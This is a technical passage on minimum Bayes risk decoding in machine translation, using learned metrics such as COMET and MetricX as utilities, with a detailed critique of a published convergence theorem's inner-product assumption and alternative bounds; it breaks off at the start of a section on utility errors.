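# COMET and MetricX as utility functions for choosing outputs, and the guarantees that non-linear metrics do not satisfy

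## How a quality metric is used to pick one output from many

A machine translation system assigns a probability to every possible string of words in the target language. Decoding is the step that uses those probabilities to produce a single translation. For years, decoding meant searching for the most probable string. Since about 2020, researchers have worked on an alternative in which the system draws many translations from the model, scores each with an automatic quality metric, and outputs the one with the highest score. This method also suits other kinds of generated text, but most of the research concerns translation because that field has long collected human quality ratings through the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). WMT runs public contests for translation systems and for the metrics that score them.

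COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, and MetricX, from Google, are often used in this work. Both are learned metrics, meaning neural networks trained on human quality ratings.

### The most probable translation is often a bad one

A translation model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The most probable translation is the mode of the distribution, and searching for it is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Exact search is too slow for practical use. Greedy decoding approximates it by taking the most probable next token at each step. Beam search, the usual choice, keeps the few best partial translations and extends them in parallel.

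In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find an English-to-German model's most probable translation of each of 2,169 sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, while beam search scored 30.3. Beam search scored higher only because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. With a larger model, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of the sentences. Dividing each translation's score by its length, a common remedy, made the lengths about right, but exact search still did slightly worse than beam search.

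A model that produces decent translations can still have the empty string as its mode, the single most probable output. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue that the problem lies more in searching for the mode than in the model. Suppose a sentence has a thousand good translations with a probability of 0.05% each, and one bad translation with 0.1%. The good translations together have half of the probability, but MAP decoding still returns the bad one. Real distributions were about that flat. When Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence for English and German news text, the samples together covered between 6.9% and 9.1% of the probability on average, and for 46.7% of the English-to-German sentences all 1,000 samples were different. For sentences where the empty string was sampled at all, it appeared about once in 1,000 draws.

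*Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on applying pretrained models, agrees that the mode is a poor choice but disagrees about the reason, and looks for what causes bad modes. The objection is fair, because a rare translation need not be bad. Either way, a translation's probability is a weak guide to its quality.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The alternative is to ask how well a translation would score, on average, if the correct answer were a random draw from the model. This takes a utility function *u(h, r)*, which gives the quality of candidate *h* if *r* is a correct answer. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the candidate with the highest expected utility for the source sentence *x*:

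$$h^* = \arg\max_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid x)}\big[u(h, r)\big]$$

The rule comes from statistical decision theory, and speech recognition and translation researchers were using it in the early 2000s. MAP decoding is the special case in which *u* is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, because the expected utility of *h* then equals its probability. Exact match is a poor measure of translation quality because it gives no credit to a correct translation with different wording.

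No computer can evaluate the expectation over all strings, or search all strings for the maximum. Eikema and Aziz replaced both with samples. They drew *S* translations from the model and used the same set twice, as the candidates *H* and as pseudo-references, which stand in for the human reference that does not exist when a system translates new text:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u\big(h, r^{(s)}\big)$$

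Averages over such samples are Monte Carlo estimates, and they get more accurate as *S* grows. But the utility must score every candidate against every pseudo-reference, so *S* samples require *S*² evaluations, which is 900 for 30 samples and a million for 1,000.

A small example shows the mechanics. The French sentence is "Le train de 9 h 15 a été supprimé", and the model has produced three candidates:

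- A: "The 9:15 train was cancelled."
- B: "The 9:15 train has been called off."
- C: "The train was removed at 9:15."

The first two are right and C is wrong. The table is a pairwise score matrix of invented utilities from 0 to 1, with candidates as rows and pseudo-references as columns.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.62 | **0.82** |
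| B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

MBR outputs A. Suppose the model gave C a probability of 0.4% and the other two 0.3% each. MAP decoding would pick C. MBR would still pick A, even with the columns weighted by those probabilities (0.80 for A against 0.71 for C), because A and B score highly against each other, while C scores highly only against itself. An empty string among the samples would score even lower because it is unlike all the others.

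Eikema and Aziz tested MBR with 30 samples, using METEOR, a word-overlap metric, as both the utility and the evaluation metric. MBR scored higher than beam search on Nepali and Sinhala, for which they had little training data (26.0 against 24.3), but lower on English and German (34.4 against 37.1). When they used the human reference to pick the best of the same 30 samples, the English and German score rose to 38.3. So the samples contained translations at least as good as beam search's output, according to METEOR, but MBR did not select them.

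The sampling method also affects the result. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compared plain sampling with nucleus sampling, which at each step draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a threshold (0.6 in the paper). Nucleus sampling biases the Monte Carlo estimate because it excludes unlikely words, but it worked much better than plain sampling. With plain sampling, selection did worse than beam search in most settings.

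### Choosing without references

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) defines quality estimation (QE) as scoring a translation from the source and the target alone. QE reranking scores each candidate this way and outputs the one with the highest score. For *N* candidates, this takes *N* evaluations instead of the *N*² that MBR needs, and no candidate's score depends on the other candidates. In the train example, a QE metric would have to detect from the French alone that C misplaces the time, whereas MBR can use the disagreement between C and the other candidates.

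*Quality-Aware Decoding* also tested a two-stage combination of the two methods, in which a weighted mix of QE scores and model probability cuts a long list of candidates to a short one, and MBR then selects the output. In the same running time, reranking with that mix could handle roughly 100 candidates, compared with roughly 50 for MBR.

### What human raters supply

Learned metrics are trained to predict human ratings, and *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the kinds of rating used at WMT. Direct assessment (DA) is a single score from 0 to 100, mostly from raters without professional training, and covers nearly 50 language pairs. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is slower but more reliable. Professional translators mark each stretch of text that contains an error and label its category and severity. A minor error generally adds 1 to the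 total and a major error adds 5, so lower is better, and the total is traditionally capped at 25, the equivalent of five major errors. Candidate C above, with one major mistranslation, would get a 5. WMT has MQM ratings for only seven language pairs from 2020 to 2024. In 2024 WMT introduced a compromise, Error Span Annotation (ESA). *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) explains that ESA raters mark errors and severities but then enter the overall score themselves instead of leaving it to a formula.

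### COMET

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built COMET on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model that turns each token of a text into a vector. COMET computes a score in four steps.

1. The encoder processes the source, the candidate and the reference separately.
2. A pooling layer mixes the outputs of the encoder's layers with learned weights and averages over the tokens, which leaves one vector per text: *s*, *h* and *r*.
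3. The metric combines the vectors into one long list of features, $[h;\ r;\ h \odot s;\ h \odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|]$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and the bars take absolute differences.
4. A feed-forward network maps the features to one number, the quality score.

Training adjusts the whole system to minimise the squared difference between its score and a human rating. The source vector appears only in combination with the candidate, because adding it on its own barely improved the results. The absolute differences alone make the score a non-linear function of the reference vector, whereas a published convergence proof for MBR requires a linear one.

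Rei and colleagues also trained a ranking version to place the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference. It did best in their tests, but the regression design lasted. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) kept that design, and *Quality-Aware Decoding* used the public model from that contest, which regresses on direct assessments, as its COMET utility. Its successor, COMET-22, remains in wide use, and WMT (2026) listed it among the planned baselines for this year's metric contest.

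The COMET family also includes CometKiwi, which is reference-free, and xCOMET, which predicts the location of errors along with a score. The largest version of xCOMET has 11 billion parameters, according to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026).

Separate encoding reduces the computation MBR needs. With 100 samples, COMET's large encoder runs only 101 times, once per sample and once for the source, and only the small feed-forward network runs 10,000 times.

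### MetricX

MetricX takes the source, candidate and reference together as one text instead of encoding them as separate vectors, so the network can compare them word by word before anything is averaged. BLEURT, an older Google metric that regresses on direct assessments, does the same with just the candidate and the reference. Because the texts are processed together, MBR with 100 samples needs 10,000 runs of the full network. MetricX outputs a predicted error score from 0 to 25, modelled on MQM. Lower is better, so MBR picks the candidate with the lowest average score.

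In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) merged the reference-based and reference-free versions into one model that accepts the source, the reference or both. They trained it first on direct assessments, then on a mixture of MQM and direct assessments. In both stages they added synthetic examples of failures that ordinary WMT data seldom contain, such as a fluent sentence unrelated to the source or a translation that omits half of it. Random samples from a model may well contain such failures.

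MetricX-25 keeps the two training stages but changes the network. Earlier versions used mT5-XXL, a 13-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model. The new one starts from Gemma 3 12B, Google's open-weight language model, which normally generates text. The developers turned it into an encoder-only model, averaged its output vectors and added a small layer, called a regression head, that produces the score. The input now also names the languages and the type of score wanted, MQM or ESA, so one model can predict both. The developers also dropped the cap of 25, because WMT now rates longer passages, in which errors can add up to more than 25.

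On WMT24 data, the change raised accuracy at identifying the better of two translations from 53.9% to 57.7% for Japanese to Chinese and from 53.2% to 55.5% for English to German. This measure also gives credit for predicting ties. Results for ranking whole systems were mixed, and the new version did worse for English to Spanish.

### Learned metrics against word overlap

BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference and penalises translations that are too short. chrF compares sequences of characters instead, combining precision and recall. Neither needs training, and both take little compute, but they handle paraphrase poorly. With A as the reference, the mistranslation C shares four of its six words with A, while the correct translation B shares only three of its seven.

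Learned metrics displaced overlap metrics as utilities because counting shared words favours the most common wording among the samples, whereas MBR needs a score that can tell a different wording from a different meaning. Rei and colleagues measured how often metrics agreed with human preferences between two German translations of the same English sentence. When their correlations are converted into percentages, the best COMET model agreed on about 71% of pairs, chrF on 66% and BLEU on 62%. In a wider and more recent comparison in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), MetricX also correlated better with human ratings than BLEU did: the rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.37 between well-resourced languages, and 0.44 and 0.26 between poorly resourced ones. *Quality-Aware Decoding* evaluated the chosen outputs themselves, and its human raters usually preferred translations chosen with learned metrics to those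 from beam search.

The lead looks less secure now than in 2022. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reported that large language models were strong at ranking systems, but that reference-based baseline metrics beat them on single segments. A year later, the language models were ahead on both tasks. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces the WMT26 results, in which the best language-model judges have an average correlation with human scores of about 0.83, compared with 0.746 for chrF, 0.736 for COMET-22 and 0.681 for the largest xCOMET.

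chrF's advantage over COMET-22 comes entirely from ranking systems, so it does not show that chrF is now the better utility. MBR chooses between outputs for single segments, and at that level COMET-22 leads by 0.610 to 0.601. This is a very small margin for a neural network over a count of matching characters, though, and xCOMET, at 0.540, is behind both.

### Two assumptions

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with a learned metric works only if the model's samples resemble good human answers and the metric measures quality, and either condition can fail while the other holds.

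MBR scores each candidate against the model's other samples, so it assumes that those samples resemble good translations. If the model often misread "supprimé", the three draws in the example might have been A, C and C. The averages would then be 0.73 for A and 0.82 for C, and MBR would output the mistranslation. A perfect metric would not prevent this, because it would correctly score the candidates against C, which is itself wrong. Eikema and Aziz give some evidence for the assumption, since their samples were closer to human translations in length and word statistics than beam search output was. But they made that comparison on text like the training data, and the distributions became much flatter on unfamiliar text. QE reranking avoids the assumption almost entirely, because it needs only one good candidate in the list, however bad the others are.

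A metric can agree well with human raters on ordinary translations and still be misleading when used to choose between candidates, because taking the highest of a hundred imperfect scores favours candidates whose scores are too high by mistake. This risk grows with the number of candidates. The human ratings behind the metrics are also noisy. When the Tencent team had ten professional annotators score the same translations from 0 to 100, their scores for a single translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average. If the same metric, or a closely related one, is used both to choose a translation and to grade it, the metric's mistakes count as improvements. For this reason, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR.

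## A convergence theorem that assumes an inner-product utility

MBR decoding aims to maximise expected utility but estimates it by averaging over a few dozen or a few hundred samples, and the error in this estimate can lead it to choose a worse translation. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives the first theoretical bounds on the resulting loss in utility. Its main result is that, under certain assumptions, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of samples *n* grows, even though the number of possible outputs is vastly larger than *n*.

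The theorem assumes, among other things, that the utility is an inner product of embeddings. The paper acknowledges that COMET and MetricX do not meet this assumption. This matters less than it seems, because a simpler argument gives nearly the same rate for any utility with a limited range. A more serious gap, unrelated to linearity, is that the proof assumes the best possible output is among the candidates.

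### Regret and its parts

Suppose that human translators would produce the translation *r* of some fixed source sentence with probability $P_{\text{human}}(r)$. The true value of a candidate *h* is its expected utility against their translations:

$$U_{\text{human}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_{\text{human}}}\big[u(h, r)\big]$$

Nobody can sample from $P_{\text{human}}$, so MBR uses the model instead. Write $U_{\text{model}}(h)$ for the expected utility against the model's translations, and $\hat U(h)$ for the average over *n* pseudo-references, which is the only one of the three quantities that a computer can calculate. Let $h_{\text{best}}$ be the output with the highest $U_{\text{human}}$ among all possible strings, and $\hat h$ the candidate that MBR picks. Regret is the difference in true value between them:

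$$\text{Regret} = U_{\text{human}}(h_{\text{best}}) - U_{\text{human}}(\hat h)$$

Adding and subtracting the other two quantities splits the regret into five differences:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Regret} ={}& \big[U_{\text{human}}(h_{\text{best}}) - U_{\text{model}}(h_{\text{best}})\big] + \big[U_{\text{model}}(\hat h) - U_{\text{human}}(\hat h)\big] \\
&+ \big[U_{\text{model}}(h_{\text{best}}) - \hat U(h_{\text{best}})\big] + \big[\hat U(\hat h) - U_{\text{model}}(\hat h)\big] \\
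&+ \big[\hat U(h_{\text{best}}) - \hat U(\hat h)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the error from using a model in place of human translators. The middle line is sampling error. Ichihara and colleagues drop the bottom line, arguing that it cannot be positive because $\hat h$ has the highest average. That leaves four terms, and the rest of the proof bounds each pair.

### The two assumptions and the bound

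Assumption 1 concerns the form of the utility. There must be a function $\alpha$ that turns each text into a vector of *d* numbers, such that

$$u(h, r) = \alpha(h)^\top \alpha(r)$$

The score is then linear in the reference's vector, so doubling that vector doubles the score, and the score against the average of two reference vectors is the average of the scores against each.

Assumption 2 is a smoothness condition. If two references are similar, swapping one for the other should not change any candidate's score by much:

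$$|u(h, r) - u(h, r')| \le C(r, r')$$

The cost function *C* can be any function that satisfies this inequality, so every utility with a limited range meets the condition. *C* is used to define a distance between the model and human translators, called the Wasserstein distance (WD) or earth mover's distance. This is the lowest total cost of turning one probability distribution into another when moving a unit of probability from *r* to *r'* has cost $C(r, r')$.

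In the train example from the previous section, suppose that human translators choose each of the two correct translations, A and B, half the time. The model produces A and B with probability 0.3 each and the mistranslation C with probability 0.4. The smallest valid cost between two references is the largest difference between their columns in the score table, which is 0.34 for A and C and 0.39 for B and C. The lowest-cost correction to the model moves 0.2 of probability from C to A and 0.2 from C to B, for a total cost of 0.146.

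Theorem 1 combines the pieces. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and for *d* of at least 4,

$$\text{Regret} \le 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d \ln d}}{n} + 2\,\text{WD}(P_{\text{human}}, P_{\text{model}})$$

We call these the confidence term, the dimension term and the distance term. The first two shrink with more samples. As Ichihara and colleagues point out, halving an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ takes four times as many samples, and doubling the samples reduces it by only about 30%. The distance term does not depend on *n*. In the train example it would allow a regret of up to 0.29, although the actual regret is zero because A is the best choice under both distributions.

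That example also shows that the distance term does not require linearity. The invented scores are not inner products, since A gets 0.88 against B while B gets 0.86 against A. The cost function and the distance still work, and they would also work for COMET or MetricX.

### Where the inner product enters the proof

The proof uses Assumption 1 in only one place, to limit the sampling error of the output that MBR picks.

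The proof does not need the inner-product assumption for $h_{\text{best}}$. This output is fixed before sampling, so its scores against the pseudo-references are *n* independent random numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their average differs from its expectation by *t* or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$.

The inequality does not apply directly to $\hat h$, because MBR selected $\hat h$ using the same samples. An output is more likely to win if its sample average is too high by chance, so the winner's average tends to be too high. Ichihara and colleagues therefore look for a bound that holds for every possible output at once, including the winner. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random noise. Each of the *n* samples is given a random sign, plus or minus, and the function whose values agree best with the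 signs is found. If some function in the family agrees well no matter which signs are drawn, the family is flexible enough for one of its members to score well by chance.

Each output *h* defines a function that maps a reference to the score of *h* against it. Assumption 1 greatly restricts this family of functions, which could otherwise fit almost anything, because there are infinitely many strings and one might happen to suit exactly the 128 references drawn. Under the assumption, each output's list of *n* scores depends linearly on the *d* numbers in its vector, so all the lists lie in a *d*-dimensional subspace. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) bounds the Rademacher complexity of such a set, and this bound becomes the dimension term.

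### What the bound is worth in numbers

Take 128 samples, embeddings with 1,024 dimensions and a 95% guarantee, so that $\delta = 0.05$. The confidence term is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{128}} \approx 0.46$$

and the dimension term is

$$\frac{36}{128}\sqrt{1024 \ln 1024} \approx 23.7$$

A utility between 0 and 1 cannot produce a regret above 1, so a bound of 24 carries no information. The dimension term falls below 1 only with more than roughly 3,000 samples, and the sum of the dimension and confidence terms only with more than about 3,300. The bound is this large partly because it is rounded up to simplify the formula. The appendix has a more exact expression for the dimension term, but it still gives 12.1 for 128 samples.

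The dimension term also seems to rest on a mistake. The textbook's limit is proportional to a constant *c*, the greatest length of any score list treated as a vector. A list of *n* scores all close to 1 has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, but Ichihara and colleagues use the maximum utility, which is at most 1, for *c*. With the correct length, the dimension term falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and its value for 128 samples is about 268 instead of 23.7.

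Linear utilities have a tighter bound that does not depend on the dimension. An output's score against itself is the squared length of its embedding and is at most 1, so every embedding has length at most 1. For linear functions with vectors of bounded length, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that the Rademacher complexity is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions. Lin and Wang (2021) state the same result in the Stanford lecture notes *Machine Learning Theory*. Using this bound in the proof replaces the dimension term with $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.18 for 128 samples. With the constants worked out, the whole sampling error is then at most 0.42 for any *d*. So the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate in the paper's abstract is correct for the sampling error of a linear utility, although it does not follow from the theorem's formula.

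Exact match, for example, is an inner product if each possible string is represented by a vector with a 1 in its own dimension and zeros elsewhere. *d* is then the number of possible strings, which makes the dimension term useless but doesn't affect the limit based on length.

The dimension term also undermines the paper's comparison with MAP decoding. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that MBR tends to converge faster, because for large enough *n* their limit for MBR is lower than their limit for MAP. In the case of unlimited training data, this requires

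$$\tfrac{1}{9}\sqrt{n \log \tfrac{1}{\delta}} \ge \sqrt{d \log d}$$

For 1,024 dimensions and a 95% guarantee, that is about 192,000 samples. The two regrets are also in different units. The paper measures MAP's regret in probability, so it cannot exceed the probability of the most likely translation, which may be a fraction of a percent. Even if MBR's upper limit were below MAP's, that would not prove MBR has less regret, because either limit may be far above the true value.

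### Why COMET and MetricX fall outside the theorem

Ichihara and colleagues name COMET and MetricX as metrics that violate Assumption 1. They explain briefly that these metrics are trained to compute the utility and estimate quality at the same time. Four features of the metrics might cause the violation, and their effects on the convergence guarantee differ.

The source sentence is the least important difference. Both metrics take it as input, and $u(h, r)$ does not. But the source is fixed within one MBR decision, so the embeddings could depend on it.

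Asymmetry does violate the assumption as written, because swapping the candidate and the reference leaves an inner product unchanged. COMET compares the candidate with the source but never the reference with the source, so a swap generally changes its score. Using different vectors for the two roles, $u(h, r) = \alpha(h)^\top \beta(r)$, would easily fix this. The bound on the Rademacher complexity would still hold, because it relies only on the score being linear in the reference's vector.

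COMET's scorer cannot be repaired in this way, because it takes absolute differences and then applies a feed-forward network, and both steps are non-linear. The score against an average of two reference vectors need not equal the average of the two scores, so one averaged vector cannot exactly replace many references.

MetricX is even further from an inner-product utility than COMET is. It encodes the texts together, so it never forms a vector for the reference that is independent of the candidate.

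For any finite set of outputs, one could write either metric's scores as inner products of some vectors, given enough dimensions and separate vectors for the two roles. The inner-product assumption therefore restricts the number of dimensions or the length of the vectors. Nothing in the design of COMET or MetricX puts a useful limit on either quantity.

### BERTScore does not qualify either

The paper claims that two example utilities satisfy Assumption 1. The first is the inner product of two sentence embeddings, which satisfies it by definition. The second is the F1 version of BERTScore, which does not satisfy the assumption. BERTScore compares texts using vectors from a pretrained language model, without any training on human ratings.

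*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) computes recall by matching each reference token to the most similar candidate token and averaging the similarities. Precision does the same from candidate to reference, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. Taking the most similar token and taking the harmonic mean are both non-linear operations. The whole metric still looks like an inner product, perhaps because the similarity of two tokens is one.

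A small counterexample, which is not in either paper, settles the matter. Take three texts whose tokens have these two-dimensional vectors of length 1:

- X has one token, (1, 0).
- Y has one token, (0, 1).
- Z has two tokens, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8).

X and Y have nothing in common, so their F1 is 0. For Z against X, the recall is 0.8, because the better of Z's two tokens has a similarity of 0.8 to X's only token. The precision is the average of 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.7. The F1 is therefore 0.747, and by symmetry it is the same for Z against Y. Each text scores 1 against itself.

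If these scores were inner products, the embeddings of X, Y and Z would each have length 1, and those of X and Y would be at right angles. The squares of Z's inner products with X and Y could then add up to at most 1, the squared length of Z's embedding. But 0.747² + 0.747² is about 1.12, so no embeddings, in any number of dimensions, can produce these scores.

A real language model might never produce the vectors in this example, but they are enough to show that the formula does not guarantee an inner product. The theorem therefore covers fewer utilities than the paper states. Of the paper's examples, it covers only the plain inner product of sentence embeddings.

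### A bound that needs no linearity

The proof requires linearity because it establishes a limit that holds for every possible string. MBR only chooses among *n* candidates, and an easier argument works for a finite list. The argument below is not from Ichihara and colleagues, but it uses only Hoeffding's inequality, which they also use. It assumes that the utility is between 0 and 1 and that the samples are drawn independently from the model.

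1. Score each candidate against the other *n* − 1 samples, leaving out the comparison with itself.
2. Consider one candidate. The other samples are independent of it, so its scores are *n* − 1 independent numbers between 0 and 1, with an expectation of $U_{\text{model}}(h)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their average is off by *t* or more is at most $2e^{-2(n-1)t^2}$.
3. The probability that this happens to at least one of the *n* candidates is at most *n* times as large. Setting $2n\,e^{-2(n-1)t^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for *t* gives $t = \sqrt{\ln(2n/\delta)\,/\,(2(n-1))}$.
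4. If every average is within *t* of its expectation, the winner cannot be more than 2*t* worse than the best candidate. In the worst case, the winner's average is too high by *t* and the best candidate's is too low by *t*.

Writing $h_{\text{top}}$ for the sampled candidate with the highest $U_{\text{model}}$, the result is that with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$U_{\text{model}}(h_{\text{top}}) - U_{\text{model}}(\hat h) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

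For 128 samples and a 95% guarantee, the right-hand side is about 0.37. Ordinary MBR also scores each candidate against itself. Differences between candidates' self-scores can add at most $1/(n-1)$ to the limit, which is 0.008 here.

The table compares this limit with the sampling terms of Theorem 1, again for 1,024 dimensions and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Samples | Confidence term | Dimension term | Limit without linearity |
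|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.92 | 94.8 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 0.46 | 23.7 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Theorem 1 is meant to cover the loss against the best possible output, whereas the last column covers only the loss against the best sampled candidate, so the two are not fully comparable. But the last column applies to COMET and MetricX as well as to any linear utility. Dropping the linearity assumption adds an *n* inside the logarithm, which grows very slowly. The published proof therefore fails for these non-linear metrics, but their sample averages still converge.

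The argument requires scores with a limited range. COMET and MetricX are regression models, and the latest MetricX no longer caps its error scores at 25, so one would have to clip the scores. The guarantee is also for the worst case, and it is still weak. On MetricX's original scale of 0 to 25, a loss of 0.37 is about 9 points, or nearly two major errors. Real losses are probably much smaller, since the scores for one sentence rarely spread over the whole range. If all possible scores for a sentence fell within a range of 0.2, the limit for 128 samples would be 0.07.

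The paper's own simulations are consistent with this. Ichihara and colleagues simulated 10,000 abstract outputs rather than text. In the tests that varied the number of samples, they took the utilities from a symmetric table of values between 0 and 1, with 1 on the diagonal, instead of building them from embeddings. Such a table need not be an inner product, yet the gap between the actual regret and the theoretical limit still narrowed as the samples increased. These simulations set *d* to 4, which makes the dimension term 0.17 for 500 samples, compared with 6.1 if *d* were 1,024.

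### The best output may not be among the candidates

The proof drops the difference $\hat U(h_{\text{best}}) - \hat U(\hat h)$ from the regret, but this difference is certain to be zero or negative only if MBR could have chosen $h_{\text{best}}$. The paper is inconsistent about whether it could. It assumes that the candidates are the full set of outputs, but its formula for MBR takes the maximum over only the *n* samples, as real systems do. If $h_{\text{best}}$ is not among the samples, its average $\hat U(h_{\text{best}})$ may well be higher than $\hat U(\hat h)$.

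Theorem 1 then fails even for a linear utility and a perfect model. Suppose four outputs have embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other, and human translators and the model both produce each output a quarter of the time. Each output scores 1 against itself and 0 against the other three, so its expected utility is 0.25. Now add a fifth output with the embedding (½, ½, ½, ½), which neither the translators nor the model produces. It scores 0.5 against each of the four, so its expected utility is 0.5. MBR never samples it, so the regret is 0.25 however many samples one draws. The theorem's distance term is zero because the two distributions are the same, and with 2,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$ its bound is about 0.16, below the actual regret.

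In translation, the single best output is unlikely to be among the samples. If the model assigns it a probability of 0.05%, 128 samples have about a 6% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 6,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz found distributions about this flat. Nucleus sampling may exclude the best output altogether.

MBR does not need to sample the best output, because one that is almost as good will do. The chance of sampling one depends on the total probability the model assigns to such outputs. If that total is 5%, 128 samples will almost certainly include at least one. If it is 1%, the chance is 72%, and if it is 0.1%, the chance is 12%. The total depends on the model and the sentence, so no general theorem can supply it.

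For any utility between 0 and 1, the regret is at most the sum of the sampling limit of 0.37 and two unquantified amounts: the difference in $U_{\text{model}}$ between the best possible output and the best sampled one, and twice the Wasserstein distance.

An experiment with COMET-22 suggests how much MBR's output depends on the candidates. Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, drew 100 candidates for each of 1,000 news sentences in four translation directions. They then used the human reference to find the best candidate in each set, which gives the score MBR would get if it always chose perfectly. From English to German, this best candidate averaged 86.32 on COMET-22's scale of 0 to 100 with plain sampling, and 89.47 with epsilon sampling, which excludes words whose probability is below a threshold (0.02 here). Real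 MBR reached at most 87.82 with the epsilon-sampled candidates, which is still higher than the score for perfect choices among the plain samples.

Good candidates and good pseudo-references can come from different sampling methods. Ichihara and colleagues note as a limitation that, in practice, a few high-quality but biased candidates work better when combined with a larger set of unbiased references. The argument without linearity extends to this case. With *N* candidates from any source and *n* separate pseudo-references, the bound becomes $2\sqrt{\ln(2N/\delta)/(2n)}$. Since *N* appears only inside the logarithm, adding candidates loosens the bound only slightly.

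### The distance between the model and human translators

The distance term formalizes the assumption that the model's samples resemble good human translations. Ichihara and colleagues note that nobody can calculate this distance exactly, because that would require going through all possible sentences. It can in principle be estimated from samples, but they cite an error that shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$. With 10 dimensions, halving that error would take about a thousand times as many samples.

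The result also depends on the choice of cost function. According to the paper, a flat cost equal to the maximum utility always satisfies Assumption 2. But if every change of wording costs 1, two distributions that rarely produce the same string are almost as far apart as possible, even if all their translations mean the same thing. The distance term is then close to 2. In the train example, a flat cost raises the allowed regret from 0.29 to 0.8. The distance term is informative only if the cost between paraphrases is low, which requires a utility that gives paraphrases similar scores.

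To get a formula without the distance, Ichihara and colleagues also analyse a simple model that only repeats the human translations in its training set. The distance term then becomes $4\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/|D|}$, where $|D|$ is the size of the training set. They call this an informal worst case, since a neural network should do better than a model that only repeats its data. The source sentence is fixed throughout the analysis, so $|D|$ counts human translations of that one sentence. A training set usually has one translation of a sentence, and for new text it has none. With one translation, the formula allows a regret of about 6.9. The proof also applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to the output that MBR picked, although that output depends on the training set, the same kind of dependence that made Rademacher complexity necessary for the samples.

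The evidence that the distance matters comes instead from experiments. Ohashi and colleagues kept the epsilon-sampled candidates fixed and changed only the method for producing pseudo-references. From English to German, the COMET-22 score ranged from 87.40 with pseudo-references from beam search to 87.82 with those from nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9. Translating with beam search alone scored 86.13. To explain the variation, they used anomaly detection to measure how much the human reference stood out from the pseudo-references. It should not stand out if the pseudo-references resemble human translations.

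One of these measures was the average distance from the human reference to its 25 nearest pseudo-references. Its rank correlation with MBR's score was between 0.89 and 0.94 in the four translation directions, with shorter distances going with better scores. Two earlier explanations did worse. The first, that samples should be unbiased, predicted the correct sign for the correlation, but its correlations were only between 0.29 and 0.87. The second, that samples should cover as much of the model's probability as possible, predicted the wrong sign. Nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9 is biased, but it did better than plain sampling, which is unbiased, in all four translation directions. This fits the theorem, where the relevant distribution is the one the samples come from. Excluding unlikely words biases the samples relative to the model, but it may bring them closer to what people write.

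The evidence is weaker than the correlations alone would indicate, because each one is computed from only six sampling setups. The correlations also depend on the number of neighbours, and fell to between 0.03 and 0.37 with all 100 pseudo-references. COMET-22 was both the utility and the evaluation metric, so the scores may overstate the differences in quality.

Another response is to improve the distribution. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, argue that few researchers have considered whether the model is a good substitute for the true distribution, especially when training data is limited. They draw samples from several versions of a model with different parameters, so that the pseudo-references do not all share one version's mistakes. This improved outputs, and the gains were larger when the versions made more diverse predictions.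 However, comparing all samples from five versions with 100 samples each requires 250,000 utility evaluations, instead of 10,000 for one version.

### Errors in the utility remain

So far the utility *u* has been taken as the correct measure of quality. In Corollary 2, Ichihara and colleagues consider what happens when MBR uses an imperfect substitute *u'*. They describe the error as a difference between embeddings, $\alpha_{\text{err}}$, and add a term to the limit on regret:

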